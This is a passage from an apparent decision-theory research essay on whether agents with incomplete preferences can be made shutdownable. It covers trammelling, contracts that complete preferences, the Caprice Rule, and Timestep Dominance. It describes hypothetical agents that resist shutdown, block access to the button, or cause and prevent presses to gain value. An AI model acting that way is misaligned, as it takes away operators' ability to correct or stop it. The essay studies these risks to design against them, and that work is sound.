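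The second result concerns options grouped into "comparability classes", where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two in different classes. The agent's choice is then guaranteed to stay arbitrary between at least as many options as there are classes. This is because the first result applies to the best option in each class: nothing in its own class beats it, and the agent can't compare it with anything in another class. If we describe each option by its class and how much money it yields, these are the options that yield the most money in each class.

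The table brings the cases together.

| What the agent knows | Main assumptions | How much trammelling |
|---|---|---|
| The whole tree | Suzumura consistency | None, by the conceptual argument |
| The probabilities of events and later offers | Also Material Planning and Preference Stability, with Plan-Independent Probabilities if the agent is naive | None, by the conceptual argument |
| Not all of its later choices, but these add no new outcomes | No natural nodes | None |
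| Not all of its later choices, and these add new outcomes | No natural nodes, transitive preferences and, for the second result, transitive comparability | Some, but the best option in each class stays open |

Petersen left unawareness in trees with natural nodes for later work, although he suspected that it wouldn't change the main conclusions.

The second result is weaker than it may sound, partly because it relies on the demanding assumption that options divide into classes, with two options comparable exactly when they are in the same class. Someone who can't rank law against philosophy may rank both above unemployment. Her options don't divide into such classes, because unemployment is comparable with two careers that aren't comparable with each other, so the result doesn't cover her. A POST-agent's trajectories do divide this way, with one class for each length, as long as the agent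 can compare any two trajectories of the same length. Its lotteries generally don't, because one lottery can be better than two others that the agent can't rank.

The theorem also protects very few options. Suppose there are a hundred long trajectories, worth $1, $2 and so on up to $100, and a single short trajectory, B. The agent turns down the $99 trajectory and chooses B. If someone then unexpectedly offers to swap B for one of the other trajectories, the agent will refuse any worth $98 or less, so ninety-eight of its hundred gaps now look like preferences for B. The theorem guarantees only that the choice between B and the $100 trajectory will stay open.

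### Whether the agent converges on complete preferences

Thornley allowed that an agent following the Caprice Rule would come to have complete preferences once it had chosen from a wide enough range of options. Petersen concludes that "Full completion won't occur". Both claims can be true of the same agent, although they seem to conflict.

Suppose the agent in our example later passes up the $100 trajectory for B as well. From then on, it takes B over any long trajectory worth $99 or less, and may take either B or the $100 trajectory. An agent with complete preferences would choose the same way if it were indifferent between B and the $100 trajectory, so our agent now acts as if its preferences were complete. Its choice between the best option in each class is still arbitrary, as Petersen's theorem requires, but indifference makes choice arbitrary just as gaps do.

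A new option can make the agent differ again from one that is indifferent between B and the $100 trajectory. If someone offers a long trajectory worth $101, the agent may still take B, whereas the indifferent agent would always take the $101. So the agent fully acts as if its preferences were complete only once it has exhausted the range of options, and it can never exhaust them if a better trajectory is always possible. This fits Thornley's qualification that completion might take a very long time or never happen.

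Neither claim shows that the agent's underlying preferences have changed. The gap between B and the long trajectories reappears at $101 because the agent had it all along. But if an agent only faces familiar options, its designers might wait a long time to see the difference.

### Whether the trammelling happens at the start

Wentworth argues that once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as though its preferences were complete and may defend the plan against its operators. He therefore objects that Petersen's account merely "frontloads" the trammelling, so that it all happens at the first moment.

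Wentworth argued that an agent can be trammelled even if we can't tell in advance which plan it will pick. If an agent's preferences became complete over many years in a direction nobody could predict, we would still say that it had been trammelled. He thinks Petersen has changed the meaning of the word and then set aside the original problem.

Petersen replied that picking a plan doesn't shrink the set of permissible ones. Suppose an agent chooses B from A, A+ and B. We can't infer that it prefers B to A+, since it might take A+ if we offered the same three options again. Likewise, if it chooses a whole plan at the start, we can't infer that it prefers that plan to the other permissible ones.

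He cares about permissibility because, he argues, an agent that regards several outcomes as permissible doesn't mind which it gets, and so doesn't mind how probability is spread among them. This follows easily for an agent that maximises expected utility, because the permissible outcomes must all have the same utility, and so must every lottery over them. The inference is less secure for an agent with preferential gaps. The agent whose two utility functions conflict had a gap between leaving an even lottery alone and paying to change it, so its preferences permitted it to pay.

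To test Wentworth's description, suppose the agent is on its way to B, and the operators will move it to A unless it gives something up to stop them, which would leave it with B−. An agent that preferred B to A would resist if it had to give up little enough, while one that was indifferent between them would give way. An agent following DSM may do either, because it has no preference between A and B−. Wentworth is wrong if he means that following DSM commits the agent to defending its plan. But he is right that DSM doesn't prevent the agent from defending it, and Petersen agreed that permitting an agent to give way isn't enough to make it shutdownable.

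The agent's behavior then depends on how it breaks ties. Another commenter suggested that the agent's starting state might break them. An agent that starts with the button unpressed would steer towards the best outcome it could foresee in which the button stays unpressed, and would do whatever this required, including preventing the button from being pressed. The same would be true of an agent that breaks ties by sticking to its present plan. Such an agent might have many permissible plans, but it would always resist the button being pressed.

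This commenter also pointed to the sweetening pump, in which an agent can trade A for B and then B for A+. Petersen answered that DSM permits the agent to end up with either A+ or B. The commenter replied that the agent's first choice is still fixed, because it has to give up A. Both are right, because the gap between A+ and B remains and the agent still has to switch from one class to the other to avoid missing a gain. If switching meant influencing the shutdown button, the operators would care about it even though the final outcome was still open.

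### What behaviour reveals

Wentworth later suggested that he and Petersen had been talking about different preferences. Petersen starts with the preferences that go into the decision rule, while Wentworth was thinking of those an observer would infer from the agent's actions. For shutdown, Wentworth wants a gap in the inferred preferences: the agent should never spend resources to get the button pressed or to keep it unpressed, but should still spend them to get better outcomes within each of these cases.

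In reply, Petersen distinguished behaviour that shows an agent has a certain preference or gap, behaviour that shows it doesn't, and behaviour that shows neither. A single choice usually shows neither, and keeping B at node 2 of the souring pump is an example. Uncertainty makes preferences even harder to infer, because a choice between lotteries also depends on the agent's beliefs. Petersen compared this to having "one equation in two unknowns".

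Some sets of choices can reveal a gap in an agent's preferences. For example, no complete and transitive ranking fits the pattern of spending that Wentworth wants. Petersen gives a more general version of this argument. Thornley's theorems imply that, if their other conditions hold, a useful agent with complete preferences won't be shutdownable. So if we could establish that an agent was both useful and shutdownable, we could infer that it had gaps.

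The behaviour could also show that there is no gap. If the agent reliably paid a small amount to get B instead of A−, under every relevant history, we would have good evidence that it preferred B. If it refused to trade B for A− only after giving up A, the evidence would be much weaker.

### Permitted plans and actual conduct

To tell whether adopting DSM has given an agent a new preference, I think we should look at the plans DSM permits. In the souring pump, these are exactly the plans that the agent's existing preferences allow when it considers the whole tree. The fixed pick at node 2 follows from its preference for A over A−, so we don't need a further preference for B to explain it. In the surprise case, B becomes fixed after the agent has made its plan, but the same preference explains why.

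For shutdown, we need to know what the agent will do under the plan it actually picks, including what it would do if operators interfered. The fact that it might have picked another plan gives operators little reassurance. Where DSM permits both giving way and resisting, it does not determine which the agent will do, so a designer needs a further principle to exclude resistance. Thornley's proposal includes one, but at the time of the exchange Petersen had not yet formally worked out how an agent that followed both that principle and DSM would behave.

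## Whether the agent would commit itself to complete preferences

An agent that can modify itself, or bind itself to future choices, might use that ability to remove its preferential gaps. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that it would gain by doing so. Wentworth had earlier described agents with gaps as committees of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto. Nate Soares persuaded him that the members of such a committee would do better to sign a contract, after which they would behave like a single utility maximiser.

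### The contract

In Wentworth and Lorell's pizza example, John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Both like sausage best and cheese least, and they get three chances to swap their pizza for one with a randomly chosen topping.

The contract removes both vetoes, which gives the pair a complete joint ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. John will sometimes get anchovy when he could have kept mushroom, and David will sometimes get pepperoni when he could have kept anchovy. In return, they can now trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni.

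Whether David should sign depends on how often each swap comes up. If chances to move from anchovy to pepperoni are far more common than chances for the other swap, he gives up a lot of anchovy for very little. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by deciding at random, as soon as the pair signs, whether each veto lapses. They set the probabilities so that the pair can expect as much anchovy as before, and the only net change is that pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom.

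The same trick works for a single agent. Suppose it starts with A− or B, with probability 0.5 each. Half the time, someone then offers it one trade, which is for B if it holds A− and for A if it holds B. The last two columns score each policy on the two conflicting utility functions used earlier. The first assigns 10 to A, 9 to A− and 0 to B, and the second assigns them 0, −1 and 10.

| Policy | A | A− | B | First function | Second function |
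|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every offer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Accept every offer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Only swap A− for B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 7.25 |
| Only swap B for A | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 7 | 2 |

Refusing every offer leaves the probabilities unchanged. Accepting every offer moves 0.25 from A− to B and another 0.25 from B to A, so B stays at 0.5 and half the probability of A− shifts to A. Accepting therefore scores higher than refusing on both functions.

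If an agent holding B got its offer with probability 0.75, accepting every offer would reduce the probability of B to 0.375. The score on the first function would rise to 6, but the score on the second would fall to 3.5, so the agent would no longer rank this policy above refusing. A draw that lets the agent swap B for A with probability 2/3 would return the probability of B to 0.5 and both scores to 4.75.

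### From a better contract to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences "strongly incomplete" if the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. Our agent's preferences are strongly incomplete, since it prefers A to A− and has a gap between each of them and B. A POST-agent's preferences fit the definition almost everywhere, because whenever it prefers one trajectory to another of the same length, it has no preference between either of them and any trajectory of a different length.

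If an agent's preferences are strongly incomplete, some contract like the one above will improve its prospects by its own standards. An agent that can bind itself therefore has a reason to keep signing such contracts until no such trio is left. According to Wentworth and Lorell, its preferences will then be those of a utility maximiser.

To see why, suppose that an agent's preferences are transitive and not strongly incomplete. If it has no preference between X and Y, and none between Y and Z, then it can't have one between X and Z, because that would make its preferences strongly incomplete. We can therefore sort its options into groups, with no preferences inside a group and a preference between any two options from different groups. For any two groups, the agent must prefer every option in one to every option in the other. If X and Z were in the same group and the agent preferred X to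 some outside option and that option to Z, it would prefer X to Z by transitivity, but there are no preferences inside a group. So we can number the groups in order of preference and use the numbers as utilities.

Some gaps can remain in name even when a utility function fits the agent. In the version with unequal offers, the draw has a one in three chance of leaving the agent unwilling to swap B for A. The agent then prefers both A and B to A− but has no preference between A and B, so a function that gives A and B the same number fits it.

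A commenter saw this as a flaw. If the second swap is three times as common as the first, the draw makes the agent refuse it two times in three, so the agent may still pass up a sure gain when it gets both offers. Wentworth answered that the contract only has to be an improvement, not the best one available. Another commenter pointed out that the proof establishes a ranking of outcomes, while maximising *expected* utility also requires conditions on how the agent ranks lotteries, such as independence. Wentworth replied that he hadn't looked into independence much.

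The contract may also fail for ordinary reasons. The gains could be too small to justify drawing it up, the members of a committee might not agree on terms, and if they expect different offers, there may be no probabilities that suit them all. These obstacles are real for two people with a pizza but weaker for one agent with one set of beliefs, because it can settle the terms by itself.

### What the contract does to the shutdown button

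*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* applies the argument to shutdown. Let B be the outcome in which someone presses the button, and let A and A− be outcomes in which nobody does. Swapping A− for B then means causing a press, and swapping B for A means preventing one. The agent that accepts every offer does one or the other half of the time. All of its gain comes from manipulating the button, although the overall probability of a press is still 0.5.

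A commenter beneath the post asked why this would be bad if the probability stays the same. Another answered that the operators want to choose when the button gets pressed. Our numbers support this answer. Suppose the agent comes to hold B because the operators would press the button exactly when they want it to stop. If it refuses every offer, they always get what they want. If it accepts every offer, the button gets pressed in half of the cases where they want it to stop and half of the cases where they don't, which is no better for them than tossing a coin.

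The contract depends on both kinds of swap being possible. One commenter imagined two people who would each rather live than die, and noted that they can't make a series of trades that passes through an outcome in which one of them is dead. Wentworth accepted that the argument may fail when a necessary trade has no chance of happening. An agent that has already shut down can't undo it, so it can swap B for A only before the press. If operators could stop the agent from causing a press, or from preventing one, this particular contract would gain it nothing.

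Operators may find it easier to ensure that manipulating the button uses resources than to make manipulation impossible. Another commenter on the post started with a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.1, A− with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.5, and supposed that the agent could change the probabilities of A+ and A− to 0.4 and 0.1. If manipulating the button uses resources, B becomes B−, and the new lottery is no longer better in every respect.

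Whether this stops the agent depends on how it ranks lotteries. Suppose each swap in our example lowers the score on both functions by 0.2. Accepting every offer then scores 4.65 on each, which is still higher than 4.5. But suppose the agent compares lotteries separately for each time of shutdown. Given no press, accepting is better, because the agent sometimes has A instead of always having A−. Given a press, accepting is worse, because the agent has sometimes taken a loss to bring the press about. Timestep Dominance therefore doesn't rank the two policies. As the commenter complained, this permits the agent to leave the button alone but doesn't forbid it to interfere.

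If the swaps were free, the same comparison would favour accepting them, since the agent would do better if the button were not pressed and no worse if it were.

### Whether the agent changes its preferences or its policy

Wentworth and Lorell usually describe the contract as completing the agent's preferences, but they add that the commitments might be better understood as policies, because the value of holding something changes. If vegetarians are offering sausage pizza for mushroom, mushroom is worth having to trade, but it loses that value as time runs out or the vegetarians leave. A policy can cover each case, whereas a fixed ranking of toppings would soon be out of date.

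An agent could carry out the policy of accepting every offer in at least three ways:

| How the agent commits | Ranks B above A− | Can still refuse B when it holds A− | Would pay a little to get B instead of A− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its ranking | Yes | Yes, but prefers not to | Yes |
| Binds its later choices | No | No | Only if the commitment covers payments |
| Follows a plan freely | No | Yes, and doesn't mind | Only if the plan includes paying |

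Rewriting an agent's ranking gives it a new preference on every account we have considered. An agent that binds its choices or follows a plan gains a new preference only if preference is reliable choice or something close to it.

We could tell these agents apart by changing the offers. Suppose that, after committing itself, the agent learns that nobody will offer A any more. Swapping A− for B is then pointless, because the other half of the bargain won't happen. The agent that rewrote its ranking will still swap, since it now thinks B is better. The agent that bound itself will still swap because it has to, and will get 2.25 on its first utility function instead of the 4.5 it would have got by refusing every offer. The agent that was only following a plan can drop the plan.

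How much binding the agent needs depends on what its preferential gap consists of. When John and David hold mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John would rather refuse but has promised to accept, so David will want the promise to be enforceable. A single agent that has no preference between A− and B isn't tempted to break its plan, so it can carry it out without being forced.

Even John doesn't have to change his preferences to keep his word. As Thoma (2024) explains in *Preferences*, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou holds that agents can rationally have disorderly preferences, and that rationality may require them to choose against a preference to avoid defeating their own ends. On this view, John can accept anchovy while still liking mushroom better. Wentworth and Lorell show that he has a reason to commit to accepting anchovy, but this isn't yet a reason to change his tastes.

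### What the Caprice Rule already achieves

Thornley replied that an agent already gets the benefit of the contract, without completing its preferences, if it follows the Caprice Rule. This rule excludes any plan with a worse result than another available plan.

In our example, the rule excludes refusing every offer, because accepting every offer scores higher on both functions. It permits the other three policies in the table, since none of them beats another on both functions.

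But under the rule, the agent must then choose arbitrarily among the remaining policies. If it tosses a coin between the two policies that accept only one kind of swap, the expected score on each function is 4.625, which is just half of the available gain. The agent gets the whole gain only if it also compares its own coin tosses with the other plans and rules out this coin toss.

The reply is a better argument that the agent would keep its preferential gaps than that it would leave the button alone. All three permitted policies involve causing a press, preventing one, or both. So an agent that follows the Caprice Rule will interfere with the button when it loses nothing by doing so, just as it would under the contract, even though its preferences are incomplete.

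### A far-sighted designer of a short-sighted agent

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for their subagents to ignore the future whenever they consider a swap but think carefully about it when they sign the contract. They suggest that this makes sense if the foresight comes from outside the agent. A designer might choose a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance, or evolution or a training process might select them.

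Thornley thinks this changes what the argument can establish. As he argued about uncertain offers, losses that an agent can't foresee give it no reason to change its preferences, and it can plan around the ones it does foresee. The argument then applies only to designers, and those who want an agent they can shut down have a reason to leave the gaps in its preferences. He allowed that training might make it difficult to keep those gaps.

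One commenter doubted that the pressure came from the agent itself. An agent with circular preferences that looks only at the present trade will keep trading around the circle, losing a little money each time, and be satisfied at every step. We expect capable agents not to do this because something outside them, such as a training process, has penalised the losses. The same commenter found it strange to imagine a process that removes dominated strategies but leaves the agent short-sighted, since foresight is usually useful. These points make outside pressure a more serious threat to the gaps, but they also suggest that the pressure would produce a far-sighted agent, which doesn't need to close them.

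### Two equally likely money pumps

Thornley also argued that even a far-sighted designer may gain nothing by committing a short-sighted agent. Suppose the agent will face one of two money pumps, each with probability 0.5. Both begin with a choice between A and B. In one, taking B leads to an offer of A+, so taking A is a mistake. In the other, taking A leads to an offer of B+, so taking B is a mistake. If the agent takes A with probability *p*, the probability that it makes a mistake is

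0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5.

The designer can set *p* to 0, to 1 or to anything in between, and the risk stays the same.

If the first pump has probability 0.6 and the second 0.4, the risk is 0.4 + 0.2*p*, and the designer can reduce it to 0.4 by making the agent always take B. To reduce it further, the designer would have to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can avoid both pumps by following the Caprice Rule. Besides lowering the risk, always taking B changes how often the agent ends up with A and with B, and the agent's preferences don't determine whether that change is an improvement.

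Making mistakes rarer isn't always worthwhile, even when preferences are complete. Suppose that giving up $10 for nothing leads to an offer of $11 in 60% of cases and to no further offer in the rest. An agent that always gives up the $10 makes a mistake 40% of the time, and one that always keeps it makes a mistake 60% of the time. But the first ends up with $6.60 on average, while the second always ends up with $10.

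These calculations don't refute the contract, because they involve an agent that can't tell which of the two pumps it faces when it makes its first choice. Under the contract, the agent can tell an offer of B for A− from an offer of A for B, and it can accept both. Thornley's example shows that a commitment helps only if the agent can use it to match its choices to what is coming.

Wentworth's objection to this kind of example was different. He said that in all of Thornley's cases, the agent is indifferent between completing its preferences and keeping them as they are, rather than preferring to keep them incomplete. He again attributed this to the small decision trees, in which he suspected most trades implicitly have a probability of zero.

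### Updateless choice

The commenter who compared the Caprice Rule to updateless choice had first tried to turn the gain from commitment into a money pump. Before the agent makes any trades, someone offers to complete its preferences for a fee. In our example, an agent that tosses a coin over each offer scores 4.625 on both functions, so it should be willing to pay up to 0.125 for a commitment to accept every offer. The commenter withdrew the idea after concluding that a Caprice agent never takes the path that makes the commitment worth buying.

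An ordinary agent stops caring about possibilities it has ruled out, whereas an updateless agent still follows the policy that looked best beforehand. The difference matters in our example because neither swap looks attractive when the offer comes. An agent that knows it holds A− has to choose between A− and B, and it has a preferential gap between them. What it would have done if it had started with B no longer affects it. Accepting every offer looks better only to an agent that doesn't yet know which it will hold.

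Thornley preferred the term "resolute choice" because an agent can update its beliefs and still stick to a plan, and because "updateless" has a distinct meaning in decision theory. Resolute and updateless agents can behave differently if someone switches them on when they already hold A−. A resolute agent may refuse B, since it never made a plan for both cases. An updateless agent would follow the policy it would have chosen beforehand and accept B. Updateless choice is therefore the riskier way for a designer to prevent exploitation, because the agent might manipulate the button to carry out a policy it never actually chose.

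### Why protecting its goals doesn't protect the gaps

Agents usually have a reason to keep their preferences. Suppose someone offers to reverse our agent's preference for A over A−. The agent would then take $1 when it could have had $2. That is a loss by its present ranking, so it should refuse the offer and might resist the change.

This reason doesn't extend to gaps, as Thornley concedes. If the agent came to prefer B to A, nothing it did as a result would be a loss by its present ranking. The same is true of larger gaps. For example, a POST-agent has a gap between a short trajectory and a long one in which it makes a million dollars, and by its present ranking it would lose nothing by coming to prefer the short one.

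Such an agent has no reason of this kind to keep the gaps in its preferences, though it doesn't need to close them if it can plan ahead. Thornley worries that it might close them anyway, since completing its preferences is one way to avoid dominated strategies. One commenter thought this would take very little, because an agent with gaps lacks only a function that breaks ties, and almost any such function would turn it into a utility maximiser.

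Thornley has considered several defences. Trainers could try to make the agent value its current pattern of preferences for its own sake, though he wouldn't want to rely on this. He also hopes that closing a gap would leave the agent enough worse off for Timestep Dominance to rule it out.

The decision theorist Timothy Luke Williamson raises a third possibility. As Thornley reports the argument, agents with gaps will often prefer to keep them, because closing a gap will lead them to choose between *other* options in ways that look bad to them now. Thornley wasn't convinced by a short version of the argument and hadn't yet read the longer one.

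We can construct a case in which this happens. An agent with two utility functions will choose between P and Q, then between R and S, and keep what it chooses from each pair.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 2 |
| R | 12 | 10 |
| S | 10 | 14 |

The agent has a gap between P and Q in the first choice and between R and S in the second. Suppose it closes these gaps by coming to prefer Q to P and R to S. Neither new preference conflicts with an old one, since R and S were already better than P and Q on both functions. But the agent will now take Q and R, which together score 12 on each function, instead of P and S, which together score 14 on each. An agent that foresaw this would rather keep its gaps and compare the pairs.

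The agent could also avoid the loss by closing all its gaps at once, with a single exchange rate between the two functions. If it gave them equal weight, for example, it would take P and S. So this version of the argument gives an agent a reason not to close its gaps one at a time without regard to the others, but no reason to avoid becoming an expected utility maximiser. For a POST-agent, a single exchange rate would also have to cover early and late shutdown.

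## Whether closing gaps leaves strict preferences intact

People who say that an agent can change its policy and keep its preferences may mean that the change overturns none of the agent's existing strict preferences (the preservation claim) or that it creates no new ones (the no-addition claim).

If an agent closes the gap between A− and B by coming to prefer B, it has gained a preference, so the no-addition claim is false of that agent on any account of preference. The preservation claim may still be true, because the agent may continue to prefer A to A−. Disputes about the Caprice Rule are mostly about the no-addition claim, and they depend on what a preference is. The preservation claim depends less on definitions, and we can settle much of it by proof.

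### Filling the gaps in a ranking

In 1930, the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved that we can extend any strict partial ordering to a complete one. A strict partial ordering is a ranking, possibly with gaps, that is transitive and never puts an option above itself. The complete ordering puts every option above or below every other and keeps every comparison in the original.

If there are finitely many options, we can fill the gaps one at a time without contradicting the old ranking. Take two unranked options, X and Y, and put X above Y. Transitivity then requires that X and everything above it rank above Y and everything below it. Suppose this meant putting V above W when the old ranking had W above V. V is either X or something above X, and W is either Y or something below Y. The old ranking would then already have put Y above X, by way of W and V, so there was no gap to fill. We can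 repeat this step until no gaps are left. With infinitely many options, the proof also needs the axiom of choice.

In our example of A+, A, A− and B, the agent can rank B above A+, between A+ and A, between A and A−, or below A−. It can also become indifferent between B and one of the others. In all seven cases, it still ranks A+, A and A− as it did before.

As far as trajectories are concerned, the theorem supports Thornley's claim that an agent wouldn't mind completing its preferences, but it guarantees only that at least one way of filling the gaps is safe. Suppose the agent comes to prefer B to A, and separately comes to prefer A− to B. Either change is harmless alone, but together with the agent's preference for A over A−, they form a cycle, which the agent can escape only by giving up one of the three preferences.

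The theorem also shows that preserving an agent's strict preferences does not guarantee that it will allow shutdown. A POST-agent could rank every long trajectory above every short one while keeping all its preferences between trajectories of the same length, and it would then be the type of agent that resists shutdown. Preservation can keep an agent safe only if the agent already has some strict preference that counts against resisting.

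### Timestep Dominance

In Thornley's proposal, that preference concerns lotteries. Suppose an agent that makes money has two options. It can leave the shutdown button alone, or it can give up a dollar at the first step to block people's access to the button. Blocking makes an early shutdown much less likely. Thornley gives these numbers, where each amount is the total the agent makes before it shuts down:

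| Option | Shutdown at step 2 | Shutdown at step 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | $1, with probability 0.9 | $3, with probability 0.1 | $1.20 |
| Block | $0, with probability 0.1 | $2, with probability 0.9 | $1.80 |

An agent that maximises its expected total will choose Block. But Leave is better by a dollar whether shutdown comes at step 2 or step 3. Block has the higher expected total only because it makes the longer, more profitable trajectory likely.

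Under Timestep Dominance, the agent compares what it can expect from each option if shutdown comes at a given time, and does this separately for each possible time. If one option is at least as good for every time and better for some time, the agent prefers it. The principle applies only when shutdown is possible at the same times under both options, since otherwise there would be nothing to compare at some of them. Here it requires the agent to prefer Leave.

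Thornley conjectures that all resistance to shutdown is like this. Resisting uses resources that the agent could have used to pursue its goal. So for any way of resisting, there should be some way of not resisting that is better for at least one time of shutdown and worse for none. If that is right, and the agent never takes an option when it prefers another available one, it will never resist.

This kind of reasoning can go badly wrong when a choice affects the probabilities of the outcomes. The philosopher James Joyce imagines a shady character who asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you come back to an intact windscreen or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the $10. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely.

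Thornley answers that the car owner has a preference the agent lacks. The owner would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep the money and have a smashed one. The agent doesn't prefer a long trajectory in which it makes $2 to a short one in which it makes $1, because it has a gap between them. If the agent closed that gap by coming to prefer the long trajectory, it would be in the car owner's position. It could still prefer Leave, but that preference would then look like a mistake.

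### Whether trammelling can reverse the preference

In a comment beneath *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley argues that trammelling won't make the agent choose Block. Trammelling makes an agent act as if it had closed a gap, and the agent has no gap between Leave and Block. Trammelling could do harm only indirectly, by giving the agent a preference between parts of the two lotteries. Suppose the agent once had to choose between the short trajectory worth $1 and the long one worth $2, took the long one, and now acts as if it prefers the long one. It might then choose Block, which makes the long trajectory likely.

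Thornley replies that a competent agent won't face these two choices in that order. To choose between the two trajectories themselves, the agent must be certain how long each will last. It must give zero probability to making $3 in a long trajectory if it takes the first option. But when it considers Leave, it gives that result a probability of 0.1. An agent that updates by conditioning on its evidence can't raise a probability from zero. Thornley adds that an agent that certain would be incompetent in other ways. Even if it heard God announce when it would shut down, it would bet everything it had against that time, with nothing to gain if it won.

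I don't think this argument covers enough cases, because near-certainty could do the same harm without any zero probabilities. Consider two lotteries:

- $1 and early shutdown with probability 0.999, or $1 and late shutdown with probability 0.001;
- $0 and early shutdown with probability 0.001, or $2 and late shutdown with probability 0.999.

Neither lottery timestep-dominates the other, so the agent may have a gap between them, and a rule of choice could make it reliably take the second. This is almost a choice between the two trajectories. An agent also moves from one type of choice to the other during its development, since Thornley's training method starts with choices between trajectories of different lengths and he expects the finished agent to face only lotteries.

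His more basic point still holds. A rule like the Caprice Rule settles only choices that the agent's preferences leave open, and the choice between Leave and Block isn't one of them. The danger is that the agent might do more than follow the rule. If it comes to value the long trajectory more highly and, like an expected utility maximiser, calculates the value of every lottery from the values of its trajectories, it will choose Block.

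### What an expected utility maximiser has to give up

No expected utility maximiser can keep all the preferences that Timestep Dominance requires. We can show this with our own derivation. Suppose there are two short trajectories, s1 and s3, and three long ones, l1, l2 and l3. The number in each label is the amount of money the agent makes, and the agent prefers more money to less when trajectories are the same length. Suppose also that a single utility function *u* over trajectories ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

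Compare a lottery between s1 and l3 with a lottery between s1 and l2. The two are equally good if shutdown comes early, and the one with l3 is better if it comes late. The agent must therefore prefer it, whatever the probabilities. Let *p* be the probability of s1 in the better lottery and *q* its probability in the worse one. For all *p* and *q* strictly between 0 and 1,

*p*·*u*(s1) + (1 − *p*)·*u*(l3) > *q*·*u*(s1) + (1 − *q*)·*u*(l2).

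As *p* approaches 1 and *q* approaches 0, the left side approaches *u*(s1) and the right side approaches *u*(l2). So *u*(s1) must be at least *u*(l2).

Now compare a lottery between s3 and l2 with a lottery between s3 and l1. The one with l2 is better if shutdown comes late and no worse if it comes early. With *p* and *q* now standing for the probabilities of s3,

*p*·*u*(s3) + (1 − *p*)·*u*(l2) > *q*·*u*(s3) + (1 − *q*)·*u*(l1).

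This time, letting *p* approach 0 and *q* approach 1 shows that *u*(l2) must be at least *u*(s3). Together, the two results imply that *u*(s1) is at least *u*(s3). But the agent prefers s3 to s1, which requires *u*(s3) to be greater than *u*(s1), so no such utility function exists.

The contradiction also tells us how the agent will misbehave. Since *u*(s3) is greater than *u*(s1), any utility function must put l2 above s1, below s3, or both. If l2 is above s1, the agent will sometimes give something up to make a late shutdown more likely. If l2 is below s3, it will sometimes give something up to make an early one more likely. An agent whose utility is simply the money it makes will do both:

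| Lottery | Expected money | Required by Timestep Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| s1 with probability 0.99, l3 with probability 0.01 | $1.02 | Prefer this |
| s1 with probability 0.01, l2 with probability 0.99 | $1.99 | |
| s3 with probability 0.01, l2 with probability 0.99 | $2.01 | Prefer this |
| s3 with probability 0.99, l1 with probability 0.01 | $2.98 | |

In each pair, the agent takes the second lottery.

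This is consistent with Szpilrajn's theorem. The preferences that Timestep Dominance requires never form a cycle, so some complete ranking of lotteries contains them all. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that an expected utility function can represent such a ranking, and the derivation shows that none can.

Thornley reaches the same limit by a different route, in a footnote proving that his agents violate the independence axiom. Take three lotteries, again giving total amounts:

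- X: $1 and early shutdown with probability 0.8, $6 and late shutdown with probability 0.2;
- Y: $1 and early shutdown with probability 0.2, $5 and late shutdown with probability 0.8;
- Z: $1 and late shutdown for certain.

The agent prefers X to Y because X is better if shutdown comes late and equally good if it comes early. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets Z instead. If shutdown comes late, the expected payoff is about $1.83 from the mixture of X and Z, and about $2.78 from the mixture of Y and Z. X rarely leads to a late shutdown, so a late shutdown in the first mixture has probably come from Z. The agent therefore prefers the mixture with Y, although independence requires it to prefer the mixture with X.

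An agent can close enough gaps to rank every trajectory while keeping all its strict preferences, but becoming a full expected utility maximiser must overturn some of its preferences between lotteries, including ones that keep it from interfering with its shutdown button.

These preferences also give the agent a reason to keep some of its gaps, because it can foresee that if it became an expected utility maximiser, it would choose lotteries it now ranks below others.

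We might not notice if the agent's preferences changed anyway. An expected utility maximiser that can barely affect when it shuts down will usually choose as Timestep Dominance requires. Suppose paying a dollar raises the chance of a $2 long trajectory, instead of a $1 short one, by only one percentage point. The agent would gain only about a cent in expectation, so it would keep the dollar. We would see the difference only when the agent had a large influence over the button.

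### The neutrality result

This limit doesn't conflict with the main result of Thornley's 2025 paper, which is that a POST-agent satisfying certain other conditions maximises expected utility while ignoring the probability distribution over trajectory lengths. We can see why by going through the steps.

Thornley first extends POST to lotteries: the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. He derives this from POST and three further conditions:

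- The agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second.
- Its preferences never form a circle.
- If it has any preference between lotteries whose lengths partly overlap, it prefers a lottery that almost certainly gives it a better trajectory and never gives it a worse one.

Thornley uses the last condition to derive a contradiction. With three equally likely states, he constructs six lotteries, each of which gives a better trajectory than the next in two states and a trajectory of a different length in the third. If the agent preferred each lottery to the next, it would also have to prefer the last to the first. So it can't have any preferences between lotteries with partly overlapping lengths.

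He then adds a second principle, which he illustrates with the ice cream wheel: an agent without a preference between some outcomes prefers not to give something up to shift probability between them. Together, the two principles imply what he calls Neutrality, a more general version of Timestep Dominance. Neutrality lets the agent's preferences within each length take any form, instead of requiring the agent to add up utilities.

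Neutrality also lets an agent choose at random between short and long trajectories without choosing at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. A competent agent never regards either action as certain to succeed. Resisting might give a 1% chance of early shutdown, and allowing it a 99% chance. Both lotteries include the same trajectory lengths, so the agent can prefer one to the other, and if resisting uses resources it could put toward its goals, it will always allow shutdown.

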